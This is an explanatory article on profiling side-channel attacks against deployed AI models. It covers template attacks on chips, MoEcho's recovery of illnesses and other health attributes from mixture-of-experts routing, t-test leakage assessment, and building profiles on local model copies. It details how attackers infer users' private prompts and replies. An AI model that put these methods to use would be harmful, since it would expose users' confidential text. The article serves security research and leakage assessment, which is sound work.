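# Profiling attacks on deployed AI models: learning from a local copy to infer a user's private text

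## What a profiling attack is and where the method came from

A profiling attack on an AI model is a method for working out what another person typed into the model, or what the model wrote back, without access to either text. For many models, the computer's pattern of timing, memory use and power draw changes with the text being processed. An attacker can run a copy of the same model on texts they choose and learn which patterns go with which texts. The attacker then looks for those patterns while someone else is using the model.

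*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic health records to test whether an attacker could infer a patient's illness from a medical chatbot's activity. The chatbot ran on a model with many subnetworks, and a spying program on the same machine estimated how hard each subnetwork worked while the model processed the patient's message. A classifier used only these estimates to pick the illness out of 116 possibilities. It was right for 99.8% of prompts that followed the same templates as its training prompts, compared with less than 1% for random guessing.

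The attacker observed the workload through a side channel, which is a physical or system effect of a computation, such as timing, memory use or emissions, that reveals something about the data. The term comes from cryptography, and the US standards agency NIST's glossary entry *Side-Channel Attack* still refers to leakage from "a physical cryptosystem".

A trace is the raw measurement that the attacker takes through a side channel, usually a noisy series of numbers. An execution footprint is a record of what the model did for an input, such as which parts ran and how much work each received. In the patient's case, the footprint is the true workload of every subnetwork, and the trace is the measurement the spying program used to estimate it. Researchers often use "trace" for both. The distinction matters because an attack can fail if the trace gives a poor estimate of the footprint, or if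 the footprint, even when perfectly estimated, fits several different texts.

The attack runs in two phases. In the profiling phase, the attacker runs a copy of the model offline on known inputs, records its behaviour and trains a classifier or similar model to map the records back to the inputs. In the attack phase, the attacker applies that trained model to measurements of the victim. *Investigating Efficient Deep Learning Architectures For Side-Channel Attacks on AES* (2023) distinguishes profiling from non-profiling side-channel attacks by whether the attacker has access to a copy. An attacker without one has to start from a general assumption about how data affects the measurement, such as that a chip draws more power when it handles a number with more binary ones. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the replies of locally hosted language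 models from processor cache activity, and they describe collecting labelled traces beforehand as standard practice.

### Template attacks on cryptographic chips

The method dates from *Template Attacks* (2002), in which the IBM researchers Chari, Rao and Rohatgi used it to recover secret keys from chips. Two kinds of power analysis already existed. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads the key from one or a few measurements, which works only if the key's effect stands out from the noise. In differential power analysis, the attacker averages out the noise over many measurements made with the same key.

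Chari and colleagues wanted to break systems that resist both simple and differential power analysis. Their main example was RC4, a cipher that sets up an internal state from the key and then keeps changing it, so an attacker can hope for only one measurement of the setup. On their test device, comparing single power traces by eye didn't help, because two traces made with the same key differed more than two made with different keys. Clear differences appeared only in averages of several dozen traces.

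Their solution was to model the noise precisely instead of removing it. The attacker needs an identical device that they can program. For each candidate value $k$ of a small piece of the secret, such as one byte of the key, they run the device about a thousand times and record the traces. They keep only the $N$ points in time at which the average traces for different candidates lie furthest apart. From those points they compute a mean $\mu_k$, which is the typical trace for that value, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how strong the noise is at each point and how far the noise at one point moves together with the noise at another. The mean and the covariance together form the template. If the noise is Gaussian, the probability density of a trace $x$ when the secret value is $k$ is

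$$f(x \mid k) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^N\,|\Sigma_k|}}\;\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(x-\mu_k)\right).$$

In the attack phase, the attacker takes a trace from the victim's device, evaluates this formula for each candidate, and chooses the candidate with the highest value. This maximum-likelihood rule treats all candidates as equally likely beforehand, which is reasonable for key bytes but much less so for illnesses. *Efficient Template Attacks* (Choudary and Kuhn, 2014) gives the general version, in which the attacker multiplies $f(x \mid k)$ by the prior probability $P(k)$.

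An invented example with two candidates, A and B, and two points in the trace shows what the covariance contributes. Let the mean trace be $(10, 5)$ for A and $(12, 5)$ for B. The noise has variance 1 at each point and a correlation of 0.8 between the points, perhaps because some background activity raises both readings together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

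Suppose the victim's trace is $(11.3, 6.2)$. Judged by the first point alone, B is 1.8 times as likely as A, since 11.3 is nearer to 12 than to 10. The second point has the same mean under both candidates, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Its reading is 1.2 above that mean, though, so noise was raising the readings at that moment, and the first reading is probably too high as well. The formula accounts for this through the squared distance $(x-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_k)$, which is 1.76 for A and 9.09 for B. The resulting densities are 0.110 and 0.0028, so with both points A is about 39 times as likely as B.

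For two equally likely candidates with the same covariance there is also a formula for how often the best possible classifier errs:

$$P_{\text{error}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erfc}\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \Delta^2 = (\mu_A-\mu_B)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\mu_A-\mu_B),$$

where erfc is the complementary error function, a standard measure of the tail of a Gaussian. $\Delta$ is the gap between the two means in units of noise. In the example it is 3.33, for an error rate of 4.8%. With the first point alone it is 2, and the error rate is 15.9%.

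The RC4 device showed the same effect on a larger scale. Chari and colleagues took 42 points from each pass through the cipher's setup loop. When they treated the points as independent, they misclassified as many as 35% of traces for pairs of similar key bytes. They then included the covariances and tested ten key bytes chosen because they were hard to tell apart. This identified the right byte from a single trace 99.3% of the time on average, and 98.1% of the time for the worst byte. They extrapolated a success rate of about 95% for all 256 possible bytes.

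Later work replaced the Gaussian model with other classifiers. *Keep It Unbiased* (Rioja, Batina and colleagues, 2021) lists linear regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks among them. The attacks still had two phases and still depended on a copy. Chari and colleagues called the need for an identical device the weakness of their approach. A template describes signal and noise under one profiling context, the conditions in which the attacker made the profile. For a language model, these are the text, the model version, the software, the hardware and the surrounding load. A profile's portability is how well it works on a device or setup other than the one it was made on.

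### Many measurements of a key, one of a prompt

A cryptographic key usually stays the same from one use to the next. An attacker can therefore measure many encryptions and pool the evidence. If the noise in separate traces is independent, the likelihoods multiply and their logarithms add, so that for $n$ traces $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the same secret Choudary and Kuhn score each candidate by

$$\log \ell(k \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f(x_i \mid k).$$

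In the two-candidate example this multiplies $\Delta^2$ by $n$, and four traces bring the error down from 4.8% to about 0.04%.

Attacks on well-protected chips rely heavily on this. Rioja and colleagues collected the best published results for a widely used set of recordings from a chip with countermeasures. On average, the attacks needed between 105 and 1,568 traces to rank the correct key byte first. An attacker can also check whether a guessed key is correct. Choudary and Kuhn describe an attacker who tries the candidates on the device in order of score until one works. Someone who has guessed another person's prompt usually has no comparable way to test the guess.

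A prompt typically goes through the model once, and the next message is a different one. Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018), in *CSI Neural Network*, ran into this problem when they tried to recover the numbers fed into a small neural network on a microcontroller from its electromagnetic emissions. Because the input changed with every measurement, they could not carry evidence over from one to the next. They found the repetition they needed inside a single trace. The network multiplies the same input by many weights, one after another, and the attackers knew the weights. They cut the trace into one piece per multiplication and treated the pieces as separate measurements of the same input. Twenty or more multiplications were enough for a reliable answer. (This attack used no profile, but the reasoning carries over.)

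Suppose a trace has $N$ features with independent noise, each separating two candidates by $\delta$ standard deviations. In the error formula, $\Delta^2$ is then $N\delta^2$, exactly as if the attacker had one feature and $N$ traces. A single feature with $\delta = 0.5$ is almost useless, with an error rate of 40%, but 64 such features reduce the error rate to 2.3%. One trace can therefore suffice if it contains enough features that do not merely repeat one another.

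Text poses a further complication that key bytes do not. Two prompts about the same illness differ in most of their other words, which also affect the computation. For an attacker who wants to learn only the illness, this variation acts as noise that better measuring equipment cannot remove. It also makes the covariance in the profile depend on which prompts the attacker chose for profiling.

### An early attack on a neural network's users

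Grover, Tople and colleagues (2018), in *PRIVADO*, applied the two-phase method to the users of a neural network. They considered a company that sells a diagnostic network as a cloud service to hospitals, which send in scans. The network runs inside an enclave, a region of memory that the processor (here one with Intel's SGX technology) shields even from the cloud provider's operating system. The scans and the network's answers travel encrypted, but the operating system can still observe which memory addresses the enclave accesses.

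Those addresses depend on the input because of a function called ReLU, which the networks apply after each hidden layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Common software implements it as a branch that overwrites a value if it is at or below zero and otherwise does nothing. Each artificial neuron therefore leaks one bit, which indicates whether its value was overwritten.

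The attacker, who controls the operating system, signs up as an ordinary customer and sends images to the service. For each image, they record the memory accesses and the class that the service returns. They turn the accesses into a list of ones and zeros and train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict the class from the list. When another customer sends an encrypted image, the attacker records the accesses again and runs the classifier on them.

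The test used standard image collections in place of medical scans. With a profile of 10,000 images, the classifier predicted the correct class for 97% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 71% of small colour photographs (CIFAR10). The networks under attack were 99% and 79% accurate on the same tasks. Bits from the last layer alone were enough for good accuracy, since neurons near the output correlate most strongly with the class.

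The test conditions favoured the attacker. Grover and colleagues profiled the same service that they attacked, so the model, software and hardware matched exactly. They measured accuracy by cross-validation, with test images drawn from the same collection as the profiling images. Each image belonged to one of ten classes that the classifier had been trained to recognise (a closed-set test). They also assumed that the attacker sees every memory address in full, which they describe as the worst case. The attacker learns only the image's class, but for a hospital that class is the diagnosis, and neither the encryption nor the enclave concealed it.

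*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) had already described a similar method. An attacker trains "shadow models" that imitate a target model and learns from them how outputs differ between records inside and outside a model's training data. As in a profiling attack, the attacker trains on their own copy, but this method uses a model's outputs instead of its execution and reveals whose records were in the training data.

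### How a language model's work depends on the text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Generation has two stages. In prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, processing only the newest token at each step and reusing stored results for the earlier ones. (Weiss and colleagues use "decode" for a different step, the table lookup that turns a token's number back into text.) An attacker can therefore observe the work for each reply token separately during decode, but can observe the work for the prompt's tokens only in combination during prefill.

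In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same weights, so the main computation follows the same path whatever the text is about. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. This saves a great deal of computation, and Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) note in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* that modern language models widely use the design. Ding and colleagues carried out their main attack on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which has 64 experts in each such layer and activates 6 per token.

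The routing works as follows. Let a layer have $M$ experts, and let $u_t$ be the vector that represents token $t$ when it enters the layer. The router computes an affinity score $\phi_i(u_t)$ for each expert $i$ and selects the $k$ experts with the highest scores:

$$S_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \phi_i(u_t) \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest scores for token } t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

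Write $I_t$ for the set of selected experts. Each of them receives a weight $g_{i,t}$: the exponential of its own score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the selected experts' scores, so that the weights add up to 1. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output $e_i(u_t)$ by its weight and adds the results to the incoming vector, which gives the layer's output $h_t$:

$$h_t = u_t + \sum_{i \in I_t} g_{i,t}\, e_i(u_t).$$

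The weights $g_{i,t}$ affect the model's answer but not which experts run, so only the zeros and ones $S_{i,t}$ matter to an attacker who observes just the execution. Ding and colleagues use them to define two footprints.

For a prompt of $N$ tokens, the expert load is the number of prompt tokens that each expert processes during prefill:

$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{N} S_{i,t}.$$

The expert sequence is the set of experts activated for each generated token, taken in order:

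$$S_t = (S_{1,t}, S_{2,t}, \dots, S_{M,t}), \qquad t > N.$$

For example, suppose a layer has four experts and each token uses two of them. A prompt has three tokens, and the router sends the first to experts 1 and 3, the second to 1 and 4, and the third to 1 and 3 again. The expert load is $(3, 0, 2, 1)$. If the first token in decode then goes to experts 2 and 3, the expert sequence begins with $(0, 1, 1, 0)$. The loads in a layer always add up to $kN$ (here 6), so an attacker who measures the load accurately also learns the prompt's length. The load doesn't show which token went to which expert, so it is better suited to guessing a prompt's topic than to recovering its wording. The expert sequence records each token separately, which makes it more useful for reconstructing a reply.

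Both footprints are wide in the sense that a single trace requires. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 26 layers with 64 experts each, so one prompt yields 1,664 load values. For the expert choices of a single token, Nuriyev and Kulp work out an upper limit on the information. Their model, gpt-oss-20b, picks 4 of 32 experts in each of 24 layers. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 from 32, which is worth at most 15.1 bits per layer and so about 363 bits per token:

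$$24 \cdot \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363.$$

Identifying one token in that model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes only 17.6 bits, though the margin is smaller than the limit suggests. Nuriyev and Kulp call the limit extremely loose, and when they counted how often each combination of experts occurs in practice, the total over all layers fell to 206 bits. That figure still counts some information twice, because the choice in one layer partly predicts the choice in another, and some of the rest is about the surrounding words, not the token.

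## Testing whether a model's execution depends on its input

Even a footprint with many numbers is useless to an attacker if those numbers vary only for reasons unrelated to the secret. To check for this before training a classifier, an assessor can run a copy of the model on two groups of prompts that differ in the sensitive attribute, record the footprints, and test whether they differ between the groups by more than chance.

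### Two prompts as load vectors

In a hypothetical example, a layer has four experts, and two of them process each token. Prompt A is "My son has a cold. What should I do" and prompt B is "My son has hemophilia. What should I do". If the model splits "hemophilia" into two tokens, both prompts are ten tokens long.

| Position | Prompt A | Experts | Prompt B | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | My | 1, 2 | My | 1, 2 |
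| 2 | son | 1, 3 | son | 1, 3 |
| 3 | has | 1, 2 | has | 1, 2 |
| 4 | a | 1, 2 | hem | 3, 4 |
| 5 | cold | 2, 3 | ophilia | 3, 4 |
| 6 | . | 1, 4 | . | 1, 4 |
| 7 | What | 1, 2 | What | 1, 2 |
| 8 | should | 1, 2 | should | 1, 2 |
| 9 | I | 1, 2 | I | 1, 2 |
| 10 | do | 2, 3 | do | 3, 4 |

The number of tokens sent to each expert is $(8, 8, 3, 1)$ for A and $(7, 5, 4, 4)$ for B. The first three tokens go to the same experts in both prompts because the model processes each token using only the text up to that point, and the illness comes later. The word "do" comes after the illness, so its vector can carry some information about the illness, and here "do" goes to different experts in the two prompts.

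The two vectors differ, but replacing "son" with "daughter" might have changed the load just as much. Showing that the load reveals the illness requires many cold prompts and many hemophilia prompts, with loads that differ more between the two groups than within each.

### Welch's t-test and the 4.5 threshold

Welch's t-test makes this comparison for one expert at a time. Let $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$ be the expert's average loads in the two groups, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ the variances, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of prompts. Then

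$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2/n_A + s_B^2/n_B}}.$$

The denominator estimates how much the difference in averages would vary from one sample of prompts to another. Suppose that over 100 prompts per group, expert 4 averages 1.6 tokens on prompts about colds and 2.4 on prompts about hemophilia, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.2. Then $t = -5.1$. If expert 1 averages 7.4 and 7.1, with a standard deviation of 1.2 in both groups, $t$ is only 1.8.

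Assessors usually report leakage when $t$ is above 4.5 or below −4.5. The convention comes from a procedure for testing cryptographic hardware, which researchers at the company Cryptography Research proposed at a NIST workshop in 2011 (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*). If there is no real difference, $t$ crosses the threshold about 6.8 times in a million, according to *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026). *Rosita++* (2021) notes that the threshold assumes more than 1,000 measurements in total. With only 200, the distribution of $t$ has heavier tails, and the rate is closer to 12 in a million. In slides by Jun and Rohatgi (2013), who helped propose the procedure, a device fails only if $t$ crosses the threshold at the same place in two independent data sets.

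### MoEcho's results, and the trouble with 1,664 tests

Ding and colleagues applied the test to DeepSeek-V2 Lite, using 100 synthetic health prompts for each illness. They recorded the true footprints in software, so the data contained no measurement noise. Each comparison consisted of 1,664 tests, one for each expert in each layer. 353 experts (21%) exceeded the threshold in the comparison of common cold with hemophilia, and 85 (5%) did in the comparison of liver cancer with colon cancer.

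At the 5% significance level common in other sciences, 1,664 tests would have produced about 83 false positives on average, almost the same as the 85 positives found for the two cancers. At the threshold of 4.5, the expected number is about 0.02, so the chance of even one false positive is at most 2%, whether or not the tests are independent. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 85 positives.

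The same threshold fails for longer lists of features. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards Sound and Optimal Leakage Detection Procedure*, calculated how often a device with no leak would fail at 4.5 (two of them, A. Adam Ding and Yunsi Fei, later worked on MoEcho). The rate is 0.7% for 1,000 independent tests, 6.6% for 10,000 and 99.9% for a million, which is a realistic length for a raw trace. To hold the overall rate at $\alpha$ over $m$ tests, they set the rate for each test to

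$$\alpha_{\text{test}} = 1 - (1-\alpha)^{1/m}.$$

For 1,664 tests and an overall rate of 1%, this gives a threshold of 4.53 with large samples, or about 4.65 with 200 prompts. So 4.5 happens to be nearly right for DeepSeek-V2 Lite, but too low for a model with many more experts.

Repeating the run reduces false positives, but not enough if the threshold is lax. *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, by Whitnall and Oswald, examines an international standard that adopted the procedure with a 5% significance level for each test. At that level, even if a false positive counts only when it recurs at the same point and in the same direction, the chance of at least one is more than half when 600 points are tested.

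Prompt length can also cause real differences that have little to do with meaning. If the prompts about one illness are longer, all the average loads rise. An assessor can match the lengths of the prompts or divide each load by the total. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) rescales its footprints, which come from a different part of the model, partly to correct for length.

For output tokens, Ding and colleagues compared groups of 100 expert sequences. Each feature here is a zero or a one, so its average is the share of occurrences in which the expert ran. "I" and the semicolon differed significantly in 333 experts, while the digits "1" and "2" differed in 87. With groups of this size, an expert that never runs for one token must run in about 17 of 100 occurrences of the other to reach the threshold. Ding and colleagues conclude from their comparisons of illnesses that topics that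 differ more affect more experts. The token results fit that trend, but it is based on only two pairs of illnesses and two pairs of tokens.

### What a pass or a fail means

A fail establishes that execution depends on the input, but not how well an attack would work. The number of significant experts is a poor guide to that. With 100 prompts per group, an expert right at the threshold has group averages 0.64 standard deviations apart. If 85 such experts carried independent evidence, the formula from the previous section would give the best possible classifier an error rate of about 0.2% on the cancer pair. If they all repeated the same evidence, the error rate would be 38%. Real experts lie somewhere in between, since many respond to the same words. Sample size matters too because, as Whitnall and Oswald point out, a large enough sample will always reveal arbitrarily small differences.

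A pass is harder to interpret. *Rosita++* limits its meaning to the particular inputs tested and the number of traces collected. How small a difference the test can find depends on the total number of measurements $N$, for which Whitnall and Oswald give the formula

$$N = \frac{4\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2}{d^2}.$$

Here $d$ is the difference measured in standard deviations, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the threshold, and $z_\beta$ is 1.645 if the assessor accepts missing 5% of real differences. With 200 prompts and a threshold of 4.5, the smallest reliably detectable $d$ is 0.87. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take about 3,800 prompts.

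An attacker can use differences far below that limit by combining many weak features. If 400 independent features each differ by 0.2 standard deviations, the best possible classifier errs 2.3% of the time. But with 100 prompts per group, each feature has roughly a one in a thousand chance of crossing 4.5, so the assessor would more likely than not find no leak.

The t-test also misses any difference that leaves the averages unchanged. If an expert always receives 5 tokens in one group and either 0 or 10, equally often, in the other, its average is 5 in both. Mikulec and colleagues propose the Anderson–Darling test instead, which compares whole distributions. On a small network that shuffled the order of its computations as a defence, it found leaking points that the t-test missed, and they used two of these points to recover part of one of the network's secret weights. The Anderson–Darling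 test still examines only one feature at a time. To catch patterns that exist only across several features, an assessor can run a small profiling attack by training a classifier to separate the two groups and checking it on fresh data.

For these reasons, Standaert (2017), in *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations*, describes the procedure as a qualitative tool and objects to using it as a certificate of safety. A clear fail is a good reason to build a profile, but a pass with 100 prompts per group is weak evidence of safety.

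### An upper bound on what routing can carry

The t-test result depends on which two groups the assessor picks, whereas the figures of 363 and 206 bits per token for gpt-oss-20b describe the variety of expert selections over text in general. Both figures come from the same chain of inequalities.

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a random outcome, and it is largest when all outcomes are equally likely. A layer that picks $k$ of $n$ experts has $\binom{n}{k}$ possible selections, so the entropy $H_\ell$ of the selection in layer $\ell$ is at most $\log_2\binom{n}{k}$. The entropy of several layers together can't exceed the sum of their separate entropies, because knowing one layer's selection can only make the next easier to predict. If $H_{\text{all}}$ is the entropy of the selections in all $L$ layers together, then

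$$H_{\text{all}} \le H_1 + H_2 + \dots + H_L \le L \log_2 \binom{n}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is 363 bits (for DeepSeek-V2 Lite it would be 680). The middle term is the 206 bits that Nuriyev and Kulp estimated on web text. This averages 8.6 bits per layer, equivalent to the router choosing evenly among about 380 combinations instead of the 35,960 available. The left-hand side is the information an observer of all the layers could receive per token, which is lower still because the layers provide overlapping information, especially layers 1 to 7.

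None of the three terms measures bits of text identity. Identifying the token takes 17.6 bits, and anything beyond that reflects the text before it, as with "do" in the toy prompts. These extra bits are still information about the user's text, but the same earlier words influence the routing of every later token, so multiplying 206 bits by the prompt's length would count those words repeatedly.

High entropy also does not guarantee that any two particular texts are distinguishable. A router could vary its selections widely over a whole corpus and still send "1" and "2" to the same experts. A very small bound can rule out an attack, but if the bound is large, one has to train a decoder on the routing to learn how much text it reveals.

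### Dense models and the return of input dependence

A dense model sends every token along the same path, so the count of work done in each part of the network depends only on the prompt's length. A t-test on these counts therefore cannot distinguish two prompts of equal length.

This applies only to which operations run. The numbers inside them can still affect a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Whether it holds also depends on the software, as the ReLU branch in Grover and colleagues' attack showed. It also covers only the arithmetic. Before the first layer, the model looks up each token's vector in a table, and the position of the row it reads identifies the token. Chen and colleagues list two earlier attacks that observe this lookup through a processor's shared cache. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* exploits the corresponding output step, in which the software turns the reply's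 tokens back into text.

Many techniques reduce a model's computation by skipping whatever a given input doesn't need, which makes the main computation depend on the input again. Two examples are mixture-of-experts routing and sparse attention. In ordinary attention, the model processes each new token using the stored results for all the earlier ones, while in sparse attention it selects a few that seem relevant and reads only those. Chen and colleagues tested sparse attention on LLaMA3-8B, a dense model, with a fixed prompt of about 2,000 tokens, and limited each query token to a tenth of it. Changing only the illness in the user's query, from obesity to asthma, changed which parts of the fixed prompt the model read most. Even "health" and "healthy" produced distinguishable patterns during decode. These are single illustrations without a significance test, but classifiers trained on such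 patterns identified attributes of a query 90.9% of the time on average across three models.

Some software also skips individual neurons that would contribute nothing, and *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) exploits this. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large one accepts or rejects them, so the number of tokens gained per step depends on how predictable the text is. *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues on the side channels this creates.

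Serving systems can also share stored results between users. If someone has recently sent the same passage, the system reuses the earlier work and answers sooner. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) uses this to extract other people's private inputs from a system that reuses passages from anywhere in a prompt, not just the beginning. Execution here depends on whether the text matches an earlier request, not on its topic, so comparing prompts about two illnesses could miss the leak. An assessor would have to compare repeated passages with new ones.

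## Building the profile on a local copy

If a test shows that a model's footprints differ with the text, the attacker next collects many footprints for texts they know. An assessor measuring the leak has to do the same.

### Which copy to run

Ding and colleagues profiled openly available models, which an attacker can run on their own machine. They added code to each model to record which experts ran, and trained their classifiers on these error-free footprints, without taking any side-channel measurements at this stage. In the template attacks on chips, by contrast, measurement noise made up half of the template. Because the profile leaves out this noise, it can be used with any side channel and any hardware. But the classifier doesn't learn to handle measurement errors, so the attack works only if the attacker can later turn the victim's trace into a nearly correct footprint.

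A separate copy is good enough because the model's weights and the text determine the routing. Nuriyev and Kulp note that a given text produces the same expert selections each time, apart from rounding. When two experts have almost equal scores for the last place among the top $k$, small variations in how a GPU orders its arithmetic can change the selection. So can quantization, which stores numbers with fewer digits to save memory.

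Weiss and colleagues profiled the victim's own server while it was running, by sending it prompts as an ordinary local user and reading the replies. A local copy would not have helped, because their attack depends on where in memory the program has placed its table of tokens, and this changes each time the program runs. With 250 specially written prompts, which took about six minutes, they could later recover the meaning of just over 55% of replies' opening segments. Ordinary questions were less conspicuous, but reaching 53% took about 7,650 of them and three hours. Unlike a profile of expert routing, this kind of profile becomes useless when the server restarts.

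### Which texts and which labels

To make prompts, Ding and colleagues turned a public set of health records into text in two ways. They wrote ten short templates (about 50 tokens) and ten long ones (about 150), each with blanks for age, gender, blood type, illness, insurer and latest medical bill, and filled them in. They also had a local language model, DeepSeek-R1, write unstructured text containing the same kind of information. In both cases the attacker chose the facts, so the text needs no separate labeling.

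The researchers tried to infer four of the facts in each prompt. Gender has 2 classes in their data, blood type has 8, age has 8 (grouped by decade), and illness has 116. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time for gender, 12.5% for blood type and age, and 0.86% for illness. The insurer and the bill also varied between prompts, but the researchers didn't try to infer them. Nearly all the short templates call the patient "he" or "his" regardless of gender, so only one word reveals the gender, whereas every pronoun in a real message about a woman would reveal it too.

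The profiling text should probably be natural language, even if the attacker only wants to learn how single tokens behave. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 passages and found that the router's preferences among experts became weaker. A profile built from lists of unconnected words could therefore describe routing that rarely occurs in real use. Nuriyev and Kulp kept their training text in its original order.

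### Which footprint to record

Ding and colleagues recorded the expert load for prompts and the expert sequence for replies. They could not use the expert sequence for prompts because during prefill the software sorts the prompt's tokens by expert and then runs each expert once on all the tokens assigned to it.

Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b over existing text in prefill and saved each token's expert selections separately. Someone who operates one machine in a distributed system could obtain such records for a prompt, at least for the layers or experts on that machine. For an attacker limited to the side channels that Ding and colleagues used, the gpt-oss-20b results are more relevant to replies, which the model produces token by token, than to prompts.

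It is less clear how much the deeper layers contribute to a profile of prompts. Wang and colleagues found that in some models, especially those trained for long reasoning, prompts on unrelated subjects used almost the same experts in the deeper layers during prefill. The differences appeared once the model began to generate. The attacker can still record every layer of their own copy with no extra effort, and the classifier can learn to ignore the uninformative ones.

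For the model's replies, the attacker must also decide which token to pair with each set of experts. Ding and colleagues observe that the experts active at a decoding step correlate strongly with both the token the model is processing and the token it produces.

### Accuracy when the profile matches

To infer the four attributes, Ding and colleagues trained a small three-layer neural network on 8,000 profiling prompts and tested it on another 2,000. The network had about 2.3 million weights but only about 69 profiling prompts per illness, so testing on separate prompts was essential. The test prompts came from the same templates, or the same text generator, as the profiling prompts. Accuracy fell on a template that was missing from the profile. The results below are for DeepSeek-V2 Lite with exact footprints.

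| Attribute | Chance | Short template | Long template | Short unstructured | Long unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 12.5% | 98.9% | 85.5% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Gender | 50% | 100% | 100% | 81.1% | 75.6% |
| Blood type | 12.5% | 99.8% | 96.1% | 45.7% | 26.6% |
| Illness | 0.86% | 99.9% | 97.9% | 56.5% | 68.8% |

With a short template, the classifier misidentified the illness in about two of 2,000 prompts. With short unstructured text, it was right 56.5% of the time, which is still 66 times the chance level. Most of the words in a template are the same in every prompt, so nearly all the variation in the load comes from the blanks, whereas in unstructured text the other words vary too.

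Ding and colleagues write that shorter inputs leak more because the private words make up a larger share of the text. But in their own results for inferring illness from unstructured text, accuracy was higher on longer prompts, both for DeepSeek-V2 Lite (68.8% against 56.5%) and for Qwen1.5-MoE (94.5% against 74.4%). With 2,000 test prompts, differences this large are far too large to be sampling error.

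A rough model suggests why length can work in either direction. Suppose $m$ tokens in a prompt depend on the secret, and each of them shifts an expert's average load by $a$ between two possible secrets. The other $N$ tokens vary from prompt to prompt, and each adds an independent variance $v$ to the load. The expert then separates the two secrets by

$$\delta = \frac{m\,a}{\sqrt{N v}}$$

standard deviations. A blood type takes up a word or two however long the message is, so $m$ stays the same, and tripling $N$ divides $\delta$ by about 1.7. But someone who writes at greater length about an illness is likely to mention symptoms and treatments, which also depend on the illness. If $m$ triples along with $N$, $\delta$ grows by a factor of 1.7. This would explain why accuracy on unstructured text fell with length for blood type and rose for illness. Ding and colleagues did not test the explanation,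 and it would depend on what DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the longer texts. For a deployment in which people describe their problems at length, their general statement about short inputs is no reassurance.

TinyMixtral, the third language model Ding and colleagues tested, leaked much less. It has 12 layers with 4 experts each and uses 2 of them per token, so a prompt yields 48 load values, compared with 1,664 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. There are 6 ways to choose 2 experts from 4, which limits the information in a token's expert selections to $12 \log_2 6 \approx 31$ bits, against 680 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. Illness accuracy was 47.3% with short templates and 9.5% with short unstructured text. Ding and colleagues call this leakage minimal, which understates it, since 47.3% is 55 times chance. They attribute the difference to the number and specialisation of the experts. That is plausible, but TinyMixtral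 is also far smaller (0.7 billion parameters against 16.4 billion) and has fewer layers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the experts.

The same method works on images. DeepSeek-VL2, a mixture-of-experts model that accepts pictures, processed photographs of celebrities with a fixed text prompt, and a classifier inferred 40 yes-or-no attributes of each face from the expert load. It was right 85.3% of the time on average. It did best on gender, glasses, hats, baldness and grey hair, and worst on details such as a pointy nose. The average is hard to interpret because some of these attributes are rare, and a classifier that always answered "not bald" would be right for most faces without using the expert load. The identification test is more informative. The classifier picked the right person out of 300 known people 25.0% of the time, against 0.33% by chance, and the right person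 was among its first five guesses 54.4% of the time. Ding and colleagues also used the expert load to help an image generator fill in the hidden part of a masked face, and the results resembled the originals more closely than those generated without it.

### Recovering a reply token by token

For replies, Ding and colleagues used multinomial logistic regression, which is about the simplest classifier available. Let $s_i$ be 1 if expert $i$ ran for a token and 0 otherwise, counting the experts of all layers together. The estimated probability that the token is $v$ is

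$$P(v \mid s) = \frac{\exp\!\left(b_v + \sum_i w_{v,i}\, s_i\right)}{\sum_{u} \exp\!\left(b_u + \sum_i w_{u,i}\, s_i\right)}.$$

Training sets the weights $w_{v,i}$ and the constants $b_v$. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, 6 experts run in each of 26 layers, so the score for a token is a constant plus 156 weights, one for each active expert. Because the weights are added, the classifier can't learn that one expert's activity is evidence for a token only when another expert is also active.

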